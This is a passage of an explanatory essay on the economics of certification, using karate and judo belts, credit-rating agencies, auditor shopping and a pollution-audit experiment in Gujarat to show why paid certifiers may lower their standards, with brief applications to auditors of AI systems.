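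*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms in a single online market* (2026) models the extreme case, in which sellers of worthless goods cannot get an outside certificate at any price. They can still grade their own goods falsely, at a cost that depends on their reputation and not on the item's price. Above a certain price, a false grade is worth that cost, so honest sellers' own grades no longer set them apart. Outside certificates still do, but only because the model assumes a false-pass rate of zero, and belt factories and certification mills don't meet that assumption.

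In theory, a certifier can sort sellers without testing them by offering a menu of prices. Celik and Strausz imagine a certifier that sells the same empty certificate at many prices and publishes what each seller paid. Buyers believe that a seller who paid more has a better product, and they pay exactly that much more for it. Sellers end up with nothing whichever price they choose, so they may as well choose honestly. That is a weak reason to be honest, at least in this simplest version of the model. Tested Green's two prices were a menu of this kind, and a careless company could buy the more expensive certificate.

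### Able candidates who cannot pay

The example so far has assumed that every student can afford the fee. Suppose instead that the strict school charges $600 and ten of its 30 able students cannot pay. All 20 belt holders are still able, so having the belt remains reliable evidence of ability. But ten of the 80 students without a belt are also able, so onlookers who treat all 80 as unable are wrong about one in eight.

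A field experiment in Ethiopia suggests that such losses can be large enough to lower the quality of the whole pool. J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* describes how researchers worked with an employer hiring clerical workers in Addis Ababa. They randomly divided 4,689 callers asking about the jobs into three groups and offered one group 100 birr, about $4.50, for completing the employer's tests. The payment raised the application rate by 11.5 percentage points, from 41 per cent in the comparison group, and attracted applicants with higher grades and cognitive scores on average. Most of the improvement came from women, unemployed people and people with little experience.

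If application costs had been screening out weak candidates, a payment to offset those costs should have made the pool worse. *The Selection of Talent*, the journal article on the experiment, estimates that applying was expensive and that it cost abler jobseekers more, the reverse of what Spence's model assumes. Jobseekers in Addis Ababa are not much like the parents of karate students, and the experiment removed a cost, whereas a karate school adds one. Still, the experiment shows that an employer or a certifier cannot assume that a cost keeps out the less able. A start-up with a sound product but little cash could also be kept out when a large customer demands an expensive audit.

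### Whether onlookers see through a lax standard

Lax grading can do harm even when people know which credentials are easy and discount them. In the example of the $300 belt, onlookers know that everyone passes, so they judge the average holder correctly, but they still cannot pick out the 30 able students. Discounting cannot recover information that the examiner threw away or never collected.

People also discount generous grades less than they should. In *Inflated Applicants*, Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013) gave 23 admissions staff at a selective university nine fictional applicants to a business degree. The staff saw each applicant's grade average and their college's average, and read that the colleges were of similar quality. They admitted 72 per cent of applicants from colleges with generous grading and 12 per cent of those from colleges with strict grading. They even admitted below-average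 students from generous colleges slightly more often than above-average students from strict ones (30 per cent against 26).

The staff may have suspected that colleges with high grades really were better, despite the instructions. Swift and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which contestants guessed strangers' weights. The researchers chose at random which contestants' guesses would count as correct within 30 pounds and which only within 4. They explained this to 156 online participants, who could earn lottery tickets by picking the best guessers. Of the contestants picked, 81 per cent had been given the 30-pound margin. Low stakes may have made the participants careless, but data on real applications to American business schools mostly showed the same pattern, although the effect was not significant in every version of the analysis.

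The employers on Freelancer, by contrast, did adjust. They see many applications and find out whether the work gets done, which is close to the repeated hiring that Spence's model assumes. A parent chooses a karate school once or twice, and a hospital may buy a particular kind of AI software once in several years, so neither gets much chance to learn what a certifier's approval is worth.

A lax school also devalues a strict school's belts if onlookers cannot tell the two schools apart. The two schools in the earlier example each have 100 students, 30 of them able. The strict school awards 30 belts and the lax school awards 100, so 60 of the 130 holders are able and a belt is worth about $460. A belt from the strict school costs an able student $500, so the able students there will give up or move to the lax school, and the strict school will have nobody left to examine. Yang and Yip (2003),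 in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, find the same process among universities, each of which ignores how its generous grades affect the average ability of students with good grades. Borrowing Akerlof's language, they conclude that bad grades drive out good ones.

An article on VoxEU argues that schools that are free to grade strategically also have more reason to improve their teaching, so employers may end up better off despite grade inflation. That defence might apply to a karate school, but it applies less well to an auditor, because the rules for certifiers forbid them to sell management-system consultancy.

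Even when people know which school issued a belt, they may not be able to tell how much skill it shows. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) models an employer who knows the school and how many good grades it gave, but not how many good students it had that year. Many good grades could therefore mean a lax standard or an unusually good class. Suppose 60 per cent of a school's students are able in one year out of three and 30 per cent in the other years, and the school cares three times as much about its able students' success as about the others'. Under the paper's formula, it promotes 60 per cent of its students in every strong year and in half of the weak ones.

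An onlooker who sees 60 per cent promoted should therefore think a strong year and an inflated weak year equally likely. In a strong year all the holders are able, and in an inflated weak year half are, so each holder has a 75 per cent chance of being able. The onlooker is right on average, but the able students of a strong year get only three-quarters of the credit they deserve. By its own measure, the school loses a quarter of what honest grading would have brought it in strong years and gains nothing by inflating in weak ones. It would do better to promise honest grades and keep the promise, but onlookers cannot see how many of its students are able, so they could not check whether it had.

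## Why a certifier paid by its client may lower the standard

In the examples so far, the exam's standard was fixed and the question was which candidates would pay to take it. But the certifier chooses the standard, usually sets the fee too, and depends on candidates' fees for its income. The standard it chooses depends on whether it can lie, whether anyone would find out, and whether it has rivals.

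### A certifier that never lies

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier with no rivals that learns how good each seller's product is and decides how much to tell buyers. The certifier cannot lie, and buyers know its disclosure rule. Lizzeri found that, under certain conditions, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

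Suppose 100 software vendors have products whose value to a buyer ranges evenly from nothing to $1,000. Each vendor knows what its own product is worth, buyers know only the range, and testing costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier grades products exactly and charges $250, a vendor with a $900 product can sell it for $900 and keep $650. Vendors with products worth less than $500 do better without a grade, because buyers will pay $250 for an ungraded product, the average value of products in that lower half. Fifty vendors buy a grade and the certifier takes in $12,500, the most it can earn from any single fee if it grades exactly.

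Now suppose the certifier sells every applicant the same certificate without an examination, as in the case Celik and Strausz analysed. Buyers again assume the worst of a vendor without a certificate, and they pay $500, the average for all 100, for a certified product. The certifier can therefore charge each vendor $500 and take in $50,000, four times as much as before.

If some products were not worth selling, the certifier would have a reason to exclude them, but no reason to be any stricter. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) quotes a passage saying that Lizzeri's certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior". This involves no cheating, because the certificate means exactly what the certifier's rule says it means. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) observes that producers have no reason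 to bribe a certifier who reveals nothing.

Stahl and Strausz trace the result to two assumptions. One is that products sell just as efficiently without certificates, so better information would only move money between sellers. The other is that the certifier charges everyone the same fee. If it could charge by grade, it could test every product, tell buyers each product's grade, and charge $900 for a $900 grade and $100 for a $100 grade. That would also bring in about $50,000, so it would gain nothing by hiding the grades. Pollrich and Strausz prove more generally that forcing a certifier to charge a flat fee leaves its profit unchanged but makes its certificates vaguer.

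Pollrich and Strausz's result weakens the case for flat fees as a cure for lax certification, but they assume that the certifier reports truthfully. If it can lie, a fee that rises with the grade gives it an obvious reason to award high grades.

*Coarse Grades* argues that a vague certificate, such as a simple pass mark, can give the public more information than exact scores, because it attracts middling firms that would not pay to have a mediocre score published.

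Vendors may also not know how good their own products are, which seems likely with AI. Celik and Strausz find that a certifier with no rivals will then get vendors to reveal what they know, but will limit tests that would reveal what even the vendors don't know. It does this because including an informative test in its cheaper options would attract vendors who expected to do well, and it would have to cut its higher prices to win them back. In one of the paper's examples, the certifier does no testing at all, although testing would cost it nothing.

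### When the certifier can sell a false pass

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can take bribes. In each period a new producer arrives with one product. The certifier can test it for a fee, or offer a top grade for a bribe without testing it. Buyers cannot see the bribe, but they learn the product's quality by using it. If the grade was false, they never trust that certifier again.

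Suppose one of the software vendors arrives each period, the fee is again $250 and testing is free. A vendor with a poor product can sell it for $250 uncertified or for $1,000 with a false top grade, so it will pay a bribe of up to $750. An honest certifier expects to earn $125 a period, because half the vendors pay the $250 fee. If it values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9), its future profit is worth nine times $125, or $1,125. It would lose that future profit by taking the $750 bribe, so it stays honest.

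A lower fee can make a bribe worth more than the certifier's future profit. At $100, four vendors in five would pay for an honest test, but the certifier would expect only $80 a period, and its future profit would be worth $720. The largest bribe would rise to $900, because an uncertified product would sell for only $100. By Strausz's formula, the certifier stays honest at any fee between about $131 and $425. A slightly less patient certifier would stay honest only if it charged more than the fee that maximises its profit.

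Sharing the market has the same effect. If two certifiers each expect half of the business at a fee of $250, each one's future profits are worth about $560, less than the $750 bribe. With these numbers, no fee would keep both of them honest. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, a business that one firm can run more cheaply than several.

The example assumes that the certifier gains as much from a bribe as the client spends on it. Strausz points out that real bribes often take clumsier forms, such as the lucrative side business that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen allegedly got from the energy company Enron. A certifier gains less from a favour than from cash that costs the client the same amount, which makes honesty easier to sustain.

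### One year's gain against future profit

The same comparison gives a simple test for a real certifier. Reputation deters it from issuing false passes if

*one year's gain from false passes ≤ chance of exposure × present value of future honest profit.*

Suppose a certifier gains $50,000 from each false pass and can earn $400,000 a year honestly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the honest profit from next year onwards is worth $3.6 million today. If exposure would end the business, a single false pass loses money on average when the chance of exposure is above about 1.4 per cent ($50,000 divided by $3.6 million). That threshold is so low that passing even one undeserving client is probably foolish.

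One hundred false passes bring in $5 million, which is more than the business is worth, so even the certainty of exposure would not deter the certifier.

Strausz's certifier never faces that second choice, because buyers discover each false grade before the next producer arrives. Real certifiers can issue many unreliable certificates before anyone notices. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had done 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz reports that people mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs. The laboratory presumably saved little on each test, but the savings added up over 40,000 tests.

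### Payment for a good result

A certifier does not need an envelope of cash to gain from a false pass if the client pays only for good news. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model this arrangement among credit rating agencies, the firms that grade bonds and other investments by how likely they are to default. Their model has five steps:

1. The agency announces its fee.
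2. It studies an investment, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and proposes a rating. Its analysis is informative but sometimes wrong.
3. The issuer, the firm selling the investment, sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it.
4. Investors see any published rating and decide how much to buy.
5. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

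No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so a rating agency that finds a bad investment earns its fee only if it rates the investment as good. The agency lies if the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation.

In the model, inflating ratings is profitable only because some trusting investors take every rating at face value. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore its inflated ratings, so if all investors were sophisticated, no issuer would pay for an inflated rating. The trusting investors may be intelligent people with little reason to check, such as fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out. When an agency inflates its ratings, they buy too much of the bad investments, and the market does worse than it would with no rating agencies.

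In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit-rating agencies that issuers of certain complex investments would pay for the initial analysis in advance, whatever its result. Bolton and colleagues find that such a rule would stop agencies in their model from lying. But if nobody can observe how carefully an agency works, an agency paid in advance will do as little as possible, and issuers who foresee this will not hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore also recommend oversight of the agencies' methods.

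They also concede, in a footnote, that issuers and agencies who deal with each other repeatedly could recreate the old incentive. This matters a great deal because most certifiers hope for repeat business. Suppose a certifier earns a profit of $10,000 a year from a client that will renew for eight more years if it passes and leave if it fails. With a discount factor of 0.9, those renewals are worth about $51,000 today. The $50,000 gain in the reputation test can therefore arise without a bribe or a fee that depends on the result. A karate school has the same incentive if it fears that a student who fails will get discouraged and stop paying tuition.

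A law can ban fees that depend on the verdict because they appear in a contract or an invoice. The hope of being rehired is harder to ban because nobody has to write it down, and the certifier may not think about it while judging a difficult case. That hope disappears only if the client's opinion of the certifier no longer matters, for example because the client must change certifiers after a few years or because someone else chooses the certifier.

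### Shopping for a verdict

Auditor shopping means choosing or replacing a certifier based on how favourable its verdict is likely to be. It can lower the standard even when every certifier is honest.

The earlier exam had 300 able and 700 unable candidates. Suppose examiners pass 90 per cent of the able and, by honest mistake, 10 per cent of the unable. If each candidate takes the exam once, 270 able and 70 unable candidates pass, so 79 per cent of the holders of the credential are able. If each candidate instead tries five examiners, whose mistakes are unrelated, and discloses only a pass, almost all the able candidates get the credential, but so do 41 per cent of the unable. About 300 able and 287 unable people then hold it, and the chance that a holder is able falls to 51 per cent.

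Trying several examiners helps a candidate only if the examiners make different mistakes. Skreta and Veldkamp make this point about financial products in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. Agencies give similar ratings to simple products, so issuers gain little by shopping for the best rating, but ratings of complex products differ enough to make shopping worthwhile. By that reasoning, developers of advanced AI systems should have much to gain from shopping for a certifier, because experts can reasonably disagree about how to test those systems.

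Outsiders seldom see a client's failed attempts. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping for ratings and that the market did not know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it. An upfront fee makes each attempt more expensive but does not stop the client from hiding the result. Bolton and colleagues would therefore require agencies to publish every rating that an issuer has paid for. They doubt this would end shopping entirely, since an issuer can still consult an agency informally before hiring it.

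A client can also shop by reputation and go straight to an easy examiner. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice*, a survey of research on certifiers, give the example of garages that test cars' exhaust emissions. A garage known for easy passes may attract more customers, which gives it a reason to pass cars that should fail. The simple test above leaves this out because it assumes that a certifier known to be lax loses business. Drivers want the pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust do not choose the garage. According to the survey, many local authorities send anonymous testers to check on the inspectors.

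### Whether competition helps

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. The software example suggests how. When the certifier charges $500 for a certificate that everyone gets, the vendor with a $900 product keeps nothing. A rival could offer to grade that product exactly for $300, and the vendor would keep $600. As the best vendors switched to the rival, the average value of the products left with the first certifier would fall, and the next-best vendors would want to switch too.

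The other two models point the other way, and the reasons lie in their assumptions.

| | Lizzeri | Strausz | Bolton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the certifier lie? | No | Yes, for a bribe | Yes, to earn its fee |
| What do buyers understand? | The certifier's rule | The temptation, and the true quality after use | Some understand the temptation, others trust every rating |
| What does competition do? | It can bring full disclosure | It pushes fees down until only one certifier can stay honest | It usually makes the market less efficient |

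Bolton and colleagues find that two truthful agencies serve the market worse than one, because an issuer with one good rating and one bad rating will publish only the good one. They also find that two truthful agencies are better than one that lies, but this comparison can arise only when few investors are trusting. They cite evidence that corporate bond ratings became more generous as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

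In the model, requiring every issuer to buy ratings from both agencies works better than having either one agency or two competing ones. Neither agency's fee would depend on its verdict, and the issuer could not hide a bad result, so investors would get two honest opinions. The number of certifiers therefore seems to matter less than the client's freedom to choose among them.

The effect also depends on which clients the certifiers compete for. A vendor with an excellent product wants a grade that sets it apart and may look for a strict certifier, as in Lizzeri's account, while a vendor with a poor product wants to look the same as the good ones. A karate school that competes for serious adult fighters may therefore have to maintain its standard, while one that competes for the parents of seven-year-olds may have to lower it.

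### Consulting for the same client

Many auditors also sell advice. Dranove and Jin recount that after Enron's collapse, US regulators barred accounting firms from auditing and consulting for the same client. Strausz suggests that separating the two may have made matters worse, arguing that a firm with less future profit to lose has less reason to stay honest.

Whether Strausz is right depends on who can withdraw the consulting work. Suppose the certifier in the reputation test also makes $200,000 a year from consulting, which it would lose if exposed. Its future profit rises from $3.6 million to $5.4 million. If its consulting clients are not the companies it certifies, the chance of exposure needed to deter one false pass falls from 1.4 to 0.9 per cent, as he would predict.

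A certifier has much more reason to give a false pass if all its consulting work comes from the company it is examining, and that company will cancel the contract if it fails. A false pass then earns the certifier $50,000 and saves consulting worth $1.8 million, and only a chance of exposure above 34 per cent would deter the certifier. The rule after Enron targeted this second case and left firms free to advise companies they did not audit.

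### Buyers who cannot or will not walk away

The reputation test assumes that a certifier loses all its future business once exposed. In practice many buyers may stay, some of them for reasons other than naivety.

Some investors need a certificate even if it tells them nothing. US regulators created a category of officially recognised rating agencies in 1975, and other rules later required ratings from those agencies. A fund that may buy only highly rated bonds needs the rating even if its managers think it is worthless. According to research that Bolton and colleagues cite, when a smaller agency, Dominion, won official recognition in 2003, its ratings began to affect bond yields differently, but only where the official status mattered. Investors had presumably not changed their opinion of Dominion's analysis.

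A purchasing department that insists on "a valid certificate" from every AI vendor creates the same sort of demand. If clients who only need to satisfy such a rule provide three-quarters of the certifier's profit and stay after a scandal, exposure costs the certifier $900,000 instead of $3.6 million. The chance of exposure needed to deter one false pass then rises to about 5.6 per cent. An accreditation body could restore the full penalty by withdrawing its approval, because the certificates would then no longer be valid.

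Warning buyers about the conflict of interest may not help much. Dranove and Jin describe researchers' argument that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed a conflict, and that people discount biased advice too little. Admissions staff who failed to allow for generous grading made a similar mistake.

Delay weakens the penalty further. Suppose the certifier gives ten false passes a year, worth $500,000 in total, and knows it will be caught. If it is caught at the end of the first year, it loses $3.6 million in profit, far more than it gained. If it is caught only after six years, the false passes have a present value of about $2.3 million, compared with $2.1 million for the lost profit, so cheating is still profitable.

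Some failures are never traced to the certifier. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell whether the rating agency lied or made an honest mistake, though they admit that this is hard in practice. It is probably harder with AI. If software advises a doctor who then misses a tumour, the cause might be the software, the scan or the doctor. Even if the software is proven to be at fault, an update after the audit might have introduced the fault. An undeserved black belt may never be exposed, because the student may never get into a fight.

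### When reputation and liability are enough

Strausz observes that documented cases of corrupt certification are relatively rare, and believes certifiers generally resist the temptation. Undetected cases are missing from that count, but the view is still plausible. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, did not survive the Enron scandal. A certifier has much more to lose than to gain from one bad verdict if its name is valuable, its customers are careful and bad verdicts are quickly exposed.

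Reputation also explains why outside certifiers are useful. A single producer may sell too rarely to have good reason to protect its own name. A certifier that works for many producers risks losing all its future business over one lie, while gaining only what one producer will pay for it. This advantage lasts only if buyers discover the first lie before the certifier has sold many more.

After the financial crisis, rating agencies argued that deliberate laxity would have been too dangerous for them. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines this argument in a formal model. According to Dranove and Jin's summary, the model shows that reputation disciplines an agency only when a large share of its income comes from rating simple products. Otherwise, Bolton and colleagues explain, the agency may build its reputation with accurate ratings and later exploit it by selling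 inflated ones. An established accounting firm that audits AI as a sideline might therefore be more careful than a start-up that only audits AI, if the firm's accounting clients would leave over an AI scandal.

Liability can help deter false passes when concern for reputation is too weak. Suppose the certifier with 100 false passes would also have to pay $20 million in damages if exposed. It would then lose $23.6 million in total, and a chance of exposure above 21 per cent would deter it. This works only if the certifier has $20 million or insurance, and the injured people can sue. When Bolton and colleagues were writing, US rating agencies had won most of the cases against them, partly by arguing that ratings were free speech.

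A certifier has a reason to be honest because exposure could end its future profit from all its clients, but it also has a reason to be lenient because a client it fails may leave. Suppose a failed client always leaves, and exposure would lose the certifier all its future profit. It will then fail a bad client only if the chance of exposure is at least as large as that client's share of its future profit. For a certifier with 40 equally profitable clients, this is 2.5 per cent, a detection rate that careful outsiders might achieve. With four clients it is 25 per cent, and with one it is 100 per cent. An auditor that specialises in the most capable AI systems has only a handful of possible clients.

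## What keeps some belts informative

Some belts are widely respected even though students pay the teacher who awards them. Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a grappling art descended from judo, is a useful case because its teachers have nearly as much freedom to sell rank as the owner of a belt factory. The International Brazilian Jiu-Jitsu Federation, which runs many of the sport's largest tournaments, leaves promotion to the student's own teacher. Its rules poster sets minimum ages and periods at each belt (IBJJF, 2016): for adults, two years at blue, a year and a half at purple and one year at brown. The teacher decides how much longer a student should wait.

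Those minimums add up to four and a half years, but a black belt often takes ten. Even allowing a couple of years at white belt, many teachers evidently make students wait longer than the federation requires. This suggests that jiu-jitsu students will accept slow promotion, which a belt factory's customers supposedly won't. It doesn't prove that the teachers have high standards, since a slow teacher also collects more tuition.

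### Opponents who resist

Jiu-jitsu students normally spend part of each class sparring, with both partners trying to pin or submit each other. A student who got a purple belt too early will keep losing to blue belts in front of the class. People who choose partners by belt therefore soon find out when a belt is wrong. Belts had a similar use in early judo. According to *World Taekwondo (WT) versus the Kukkiwon* (Moenig and Choi, 2024), Kano wanted to recognise students' rough level at a glance when he visited affiliated clubs, and to match them fairly for sparring.

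Sparring within one school only compares its students with each other. If the teacher lowers the standard for everyone, the purple belts will still beat the blue belts, and nobody will notice the change unless someone from outside the school comes in to spar.

Clubb describes how the Gracie family, who made Brazilian jiu-jitsu famous, goaded other fighters through newspaper advertisements that offered to injure anyone free of charge. The fights took place in garages, on beaches and in martial-arts schools, under rules that allowed almost anything. The family later took the challenge to the United States, where it grew into the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The matches were advertising, and the family presumably chose its fighters with care, so a win was poor evidence about an average paying student. Still, a family that could not fight would have been foolish to make the offer, so it worked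 rather like the guarantees that Akerlof recommended to sellers of good cars.

A public fight is a check on a fighter's skill only if nobody has arranged the result. Clubb recounts that catch wrestlers in British music halls wrestled members of the audience. The strain of fighting strangers almost every night and the public's taste for a good show led to staged bouts and eventually to modern professional wrestling.

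Tournaments depend less on one family. Jiu-jitsu competitors normally enter by belt, so students promoted too early lose to better ones. The federation publishes results and ranks academies as well as athletes, which gives teachers a reason to care how their students do. Under the earlier reputation test, open competition raises the chance of exposure, but only for students who compete. A parent who looks up a school's medals learns only about the few students who entered and won.

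The federation also sells a certificate. IBJJF's *Black Belt Certification* lists a price of $400 for the first certificate and $150 for each renewal. A black belt needs to renew only to certify a new degree. Applicants can show that they have taken part in the federation's activities by proving, among other things, that they kept up their membership or registered for a championship, even if they never won a match there. A teacher can head an academy without the certificate. Another federation, SJJIF, checks its members' promotions with their professors to protect "belt integrity", according to its *Brazilian Jiu-Jitsu Belts and Stripes Graduation System*. This should catch people who invented a belt, but not those whose professor promoted them too generously.

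### Ten wins for a black belt

Judo federations can make contest results part of the requirements for a grade. The British Judo Association's *Dan Grade Promotion Syllabus* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires candidates for first dan on the competitive route to earn 100 points. A win by ippon, the full score that ends a contest, earns ten points. Candidates can earn points at approved tournaments or at promotion examinations, where opponents are normally of the same grade. They must also demonstrate techniques to an examiner and hold a certificate in a kata, a set sequence performed with a partner.

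Someone who does well enough at a promotion examination doesn't need to earn the points. Candidates under 30 must win their first two contests by ippon and then beat three more opponents the same way. At least two Senior Examiners preside, and they avoid matching members of the same club where possible.

The candidates pay for all this. The association charges each a £12 levy, and any other examination fee goes elsewhere, presumably to the organisers. But the examiners cannot easily please everyone who has paid. A karate teacher can pass a weak student without harming anyone in the room, whereas examiners who give one candidate an undeserved win take a result away from another paying candidate, who was on the mat and knows what happened.

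Candidates could still cheat by helping each other. Several of the association's rules make this harder, whatever their original purpose. A win by default, withdrawal or disqualification earns no points. At a tournament, nobody can earn more than 20 points from the same opponent. Examiners can also refuse to record the points of anyone who feigns injury to avoid further contests.

Of the two ways to qualify by contest, winning five in a row excludes weak candidates much better than collecting points. If contests are independent, a candidate who wins 90 per cent of them by ippon has a 59 per cent chance of winning five in a row, while one who wins half has a 3 per cent chance. Points do not expire and candidates may enter as many examinations as they like, so even a weak candidate can qualify eventually. Someone who wins one contest in five by ippon will reach 100 points from those wins alone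 after about 50 contests. At two contests per examination, that means 25 examinations and £300 in levies.

The points card then lists ten wins and omits the other 40 contests, much as a company that shops for an auditor shows only the favourable report. But the judo candidate needs ten successes, while the company needs only one. Weak candidates also have to spend far more time and money than strong ones, as Spence's model requires for a credential to be useful.

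A contest result also depends on who enters, because the better fighters in a weak group may not be very good. The usual examination needs at least six candidates, and very heavy, very light and female judo players can struggle to find suitable opponents. The association therefore holds extra gradings for some weight groups and lets examiners change the format if a senior official approves the change that day.

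### Black belts without a contest

The British association also lets candidates earn any grade from first to fifth dan by showing technical knowledge, without winning contests. The examiner may charge "whatever assessment fee is appropriate", and registering the promotion costs another £50. No opponent loses anything if the examiner is generous. The association can also promote people over 70 after reviewing their careers, and people with a terminal illness on compassionate grounds. These are decent reasons to honour someone, but the belt is black in every case, so a stranger cannot tell how its wearer earned it without asking for the record.

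Southampton University Judo Club's *Grading Syllabus* reports that in 2008 the British judo association replaced the contest element of its grades below black belt with a requirement for more technical knowledge.

Canada has made the technical examination harder to avoid. Since January 2025, Judo Canada's *National Grading Syllabus* (2025) has required every ordinary candidate for first dan to face a provincial or territorial committee, even one who has won enough contests. Two of the examiners must rank at least one dan above the candidate. The candidate's teacher comments on the application but does not decide it, and the candidate pays the national federation. This separates teaching from examining, although examiners in a small province probably know many of the teachers.

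Judo Canada's technical route also rewards service. A year of regular practice earns 25 points, a year on a national committee earns ten, and keeping time at a provincial tournament earns three. Attendance alone is not enough, and these candidates must still pass the examination, but their eligibility for it depends partly on their service.

### Time served

A minimum time at each grade prevents a beginner from simply buying a black belt. Time served is weak evidence of skill, because an untalented student can wait as easily as a talented one, unless the untalented tend to get bored and quit. The rule also brings in money, because in both British judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu, time counts only while the student is registered with the federation.

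Waiting periods are more informative when skilled students can shorten them. In USA Judo's *Promotion Recommendation Procedures* (2025), the time needed for first dan falls from three years for someone who does not compete to six months for someone with 20 contest points. IBJJF likewise sets no minimum period for adults who win a world championship at blue, purple or brown belt. At the Kodokan, judo's oldest school, a long enough run of wins in a contest between a red and a white team earns promotion on the same day, according to its *Dan Grading System*.

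### Taekwondo's central certificate

Judo players can earn a dan grade by winning contests, but Moenig and Choi explain that taekwondo athletes need at least a first dan from the Kukkiwon before they can compete at the Olympics or other large international events. A brilliant fighter must therefore get the certificate even if it shows nothing that their victories don't already show. Bond funds were in much the same position when they needed an official rating, whatever their managers thought of it.

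The Kukkiwon's name appears on certificates around the world, but who examines the candidate varies. In Britain, a club that wants to host a test chooses at least three examiners. British Taekwondo's *Dan Promotion Test Policy* (2023) requires the club to select one of them from an approved, published list, and that examiner must hold sixth dan or higher. Kukkiwon New Zealand Office's *Examination and Grading information* describes a looser system for the first three dan grades, in which the person who recommends the candidate also conducts the examination. Separate examinations begin at fourth dan.

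Australian Taekwondo asks for video evidence with applications, so that someone other than the examiner can look at the performance. Its *Kukkiwon Dan Promotion Test Policy Update* (2025) announced an exemption for eighth- and ninth-dan masters with a suitable examiner's qualification. Masters who teach still have a reason to pass their paying students, even if they may well be the best judges of taekwondo in the country.

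Central certificates solved an older problem in Korean taekwondo, which once consisted of rival schools, called gwan, that awarded their own ranks and did not recognise each other's. Moenig and Choi observe that this helped keep students loyal, since a student who left would lose their rank. The gwan officially lost the right to promote black belts in 1978, and the Kukkiwon eventually took over promotions, which let students carry a rank from one school to another.

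The change also created a monopoly, the Kukkiwon, whose main source of revenue is dan promotion. In 2017 leading members of World Taekwondo, the separate body that runs international competition, threatened that income by suggesting issuing their own dan certificates. Local associations have power too. The Asia Business Daily's *Regular Promotion Examinations to Be Held for Students of Unregistered Dojangs* reports that South Korea's Fair Trade Commission investigated the Seoul association for unfairly refusing to register members. Students at unregistered schools could not take dan examinations, and a school that cannot offer them struggles to attract students. Strausz's model suggests that a monopoly has more to lose from dishonesty, but that does not protect schools from being shut out.

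| | Brazilian jiu-jitsu (IBJJF) | British judo, competitive route | Kukkiwon dan in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | The student's professor | Opponents in contests, with Senior Examiners | A panel recruited by the host club |
| Who earns money | The school, and the federation through memberships and certificates | The association through its levy, and probably the organisers | The Kukkiwon, and possibly the host and examiners |
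| What an outsider can check | Tournament results, if the student competes | The candidate's points record, if the candidate shows it | Whether the lead examiner is on the approved list |

All three systems may be less strict in practice than on paper, because a federation's rules describe what examiners should do. The judo rules are harder for an examiner to ignore, because a defeated opponent is likely to complain.

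### What winning leaves out

Contests measure only what their rules allow. The British judo syllabus now covers 100 techniques, some of them too dangerous for competition, so winning contests can't show whether a candidate can perform those. The British Judo Association lets candidates explain them to the examiner instead of applying them (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). Similarly, a jiu-jitsu champion has shown that they can grapple under tournament rules, which is only part of what someone worried about a street attack wants to know.

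Competition can also make a belt understate its holder's skill. A strong blue belt who stays at blue faces easier opponents and wins more medals, and the teacher shares the credit. Competitors call this sandbagging. The IBJJF poster sets a minimum time at each belt but no maximum. World champions are exempt from the minimum, so a teacher can promote them sooner but doesn't have to. Sandbagging is unfair to opponents, but it does less harm to someone who relies on the belt as proof of a minimum standard, such as a parent hiring an instructor, because the holder is better than the belt indicates.

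Higher grades are easy to mistake for a measure of fighting ability. Judo Canada puts most weight on contest ability up to third dan, on technique from third to fifth, and on personal commitment and influence from sixth dan upwards. A sixth dan may therefore lose to a second dan half their age even though both grades are correct.

The standard for a first dan also varies. Clubb mentions that the American karate champion Joe Lewis earned his in Okinawa after seven months, a pace that Western schools would disapprove of. When judo and karate clubs first opened in Britain, their teachers were usually not black belts, which may help explain the rank's prestige there. In its guidelines for candidates living abroad, the Kodokan warns that dan grades from national federations may not correspond to its own (Kodokan, 2026).

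## What happened when auditors' pay and selection changed

The evidence on belts consists mostly of rule books and anecdotes. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment on pollution auditing in Gujarat, a state in western India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change auditors' terms of work at about half of 473 industrial plants, chosen at random. They left the other plants under the old system and had independent teams measure pollution at both groups.

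Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, sampled the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed the regulator's certification, could lose it for a false report, and had to stop auditing a plant after three years. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. The three-year limit kept auditors from relying on one client indefinitely, but an auditor known for easy reports could still expect work from other plants.

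### A random auditor, a flat fee and a second measurement

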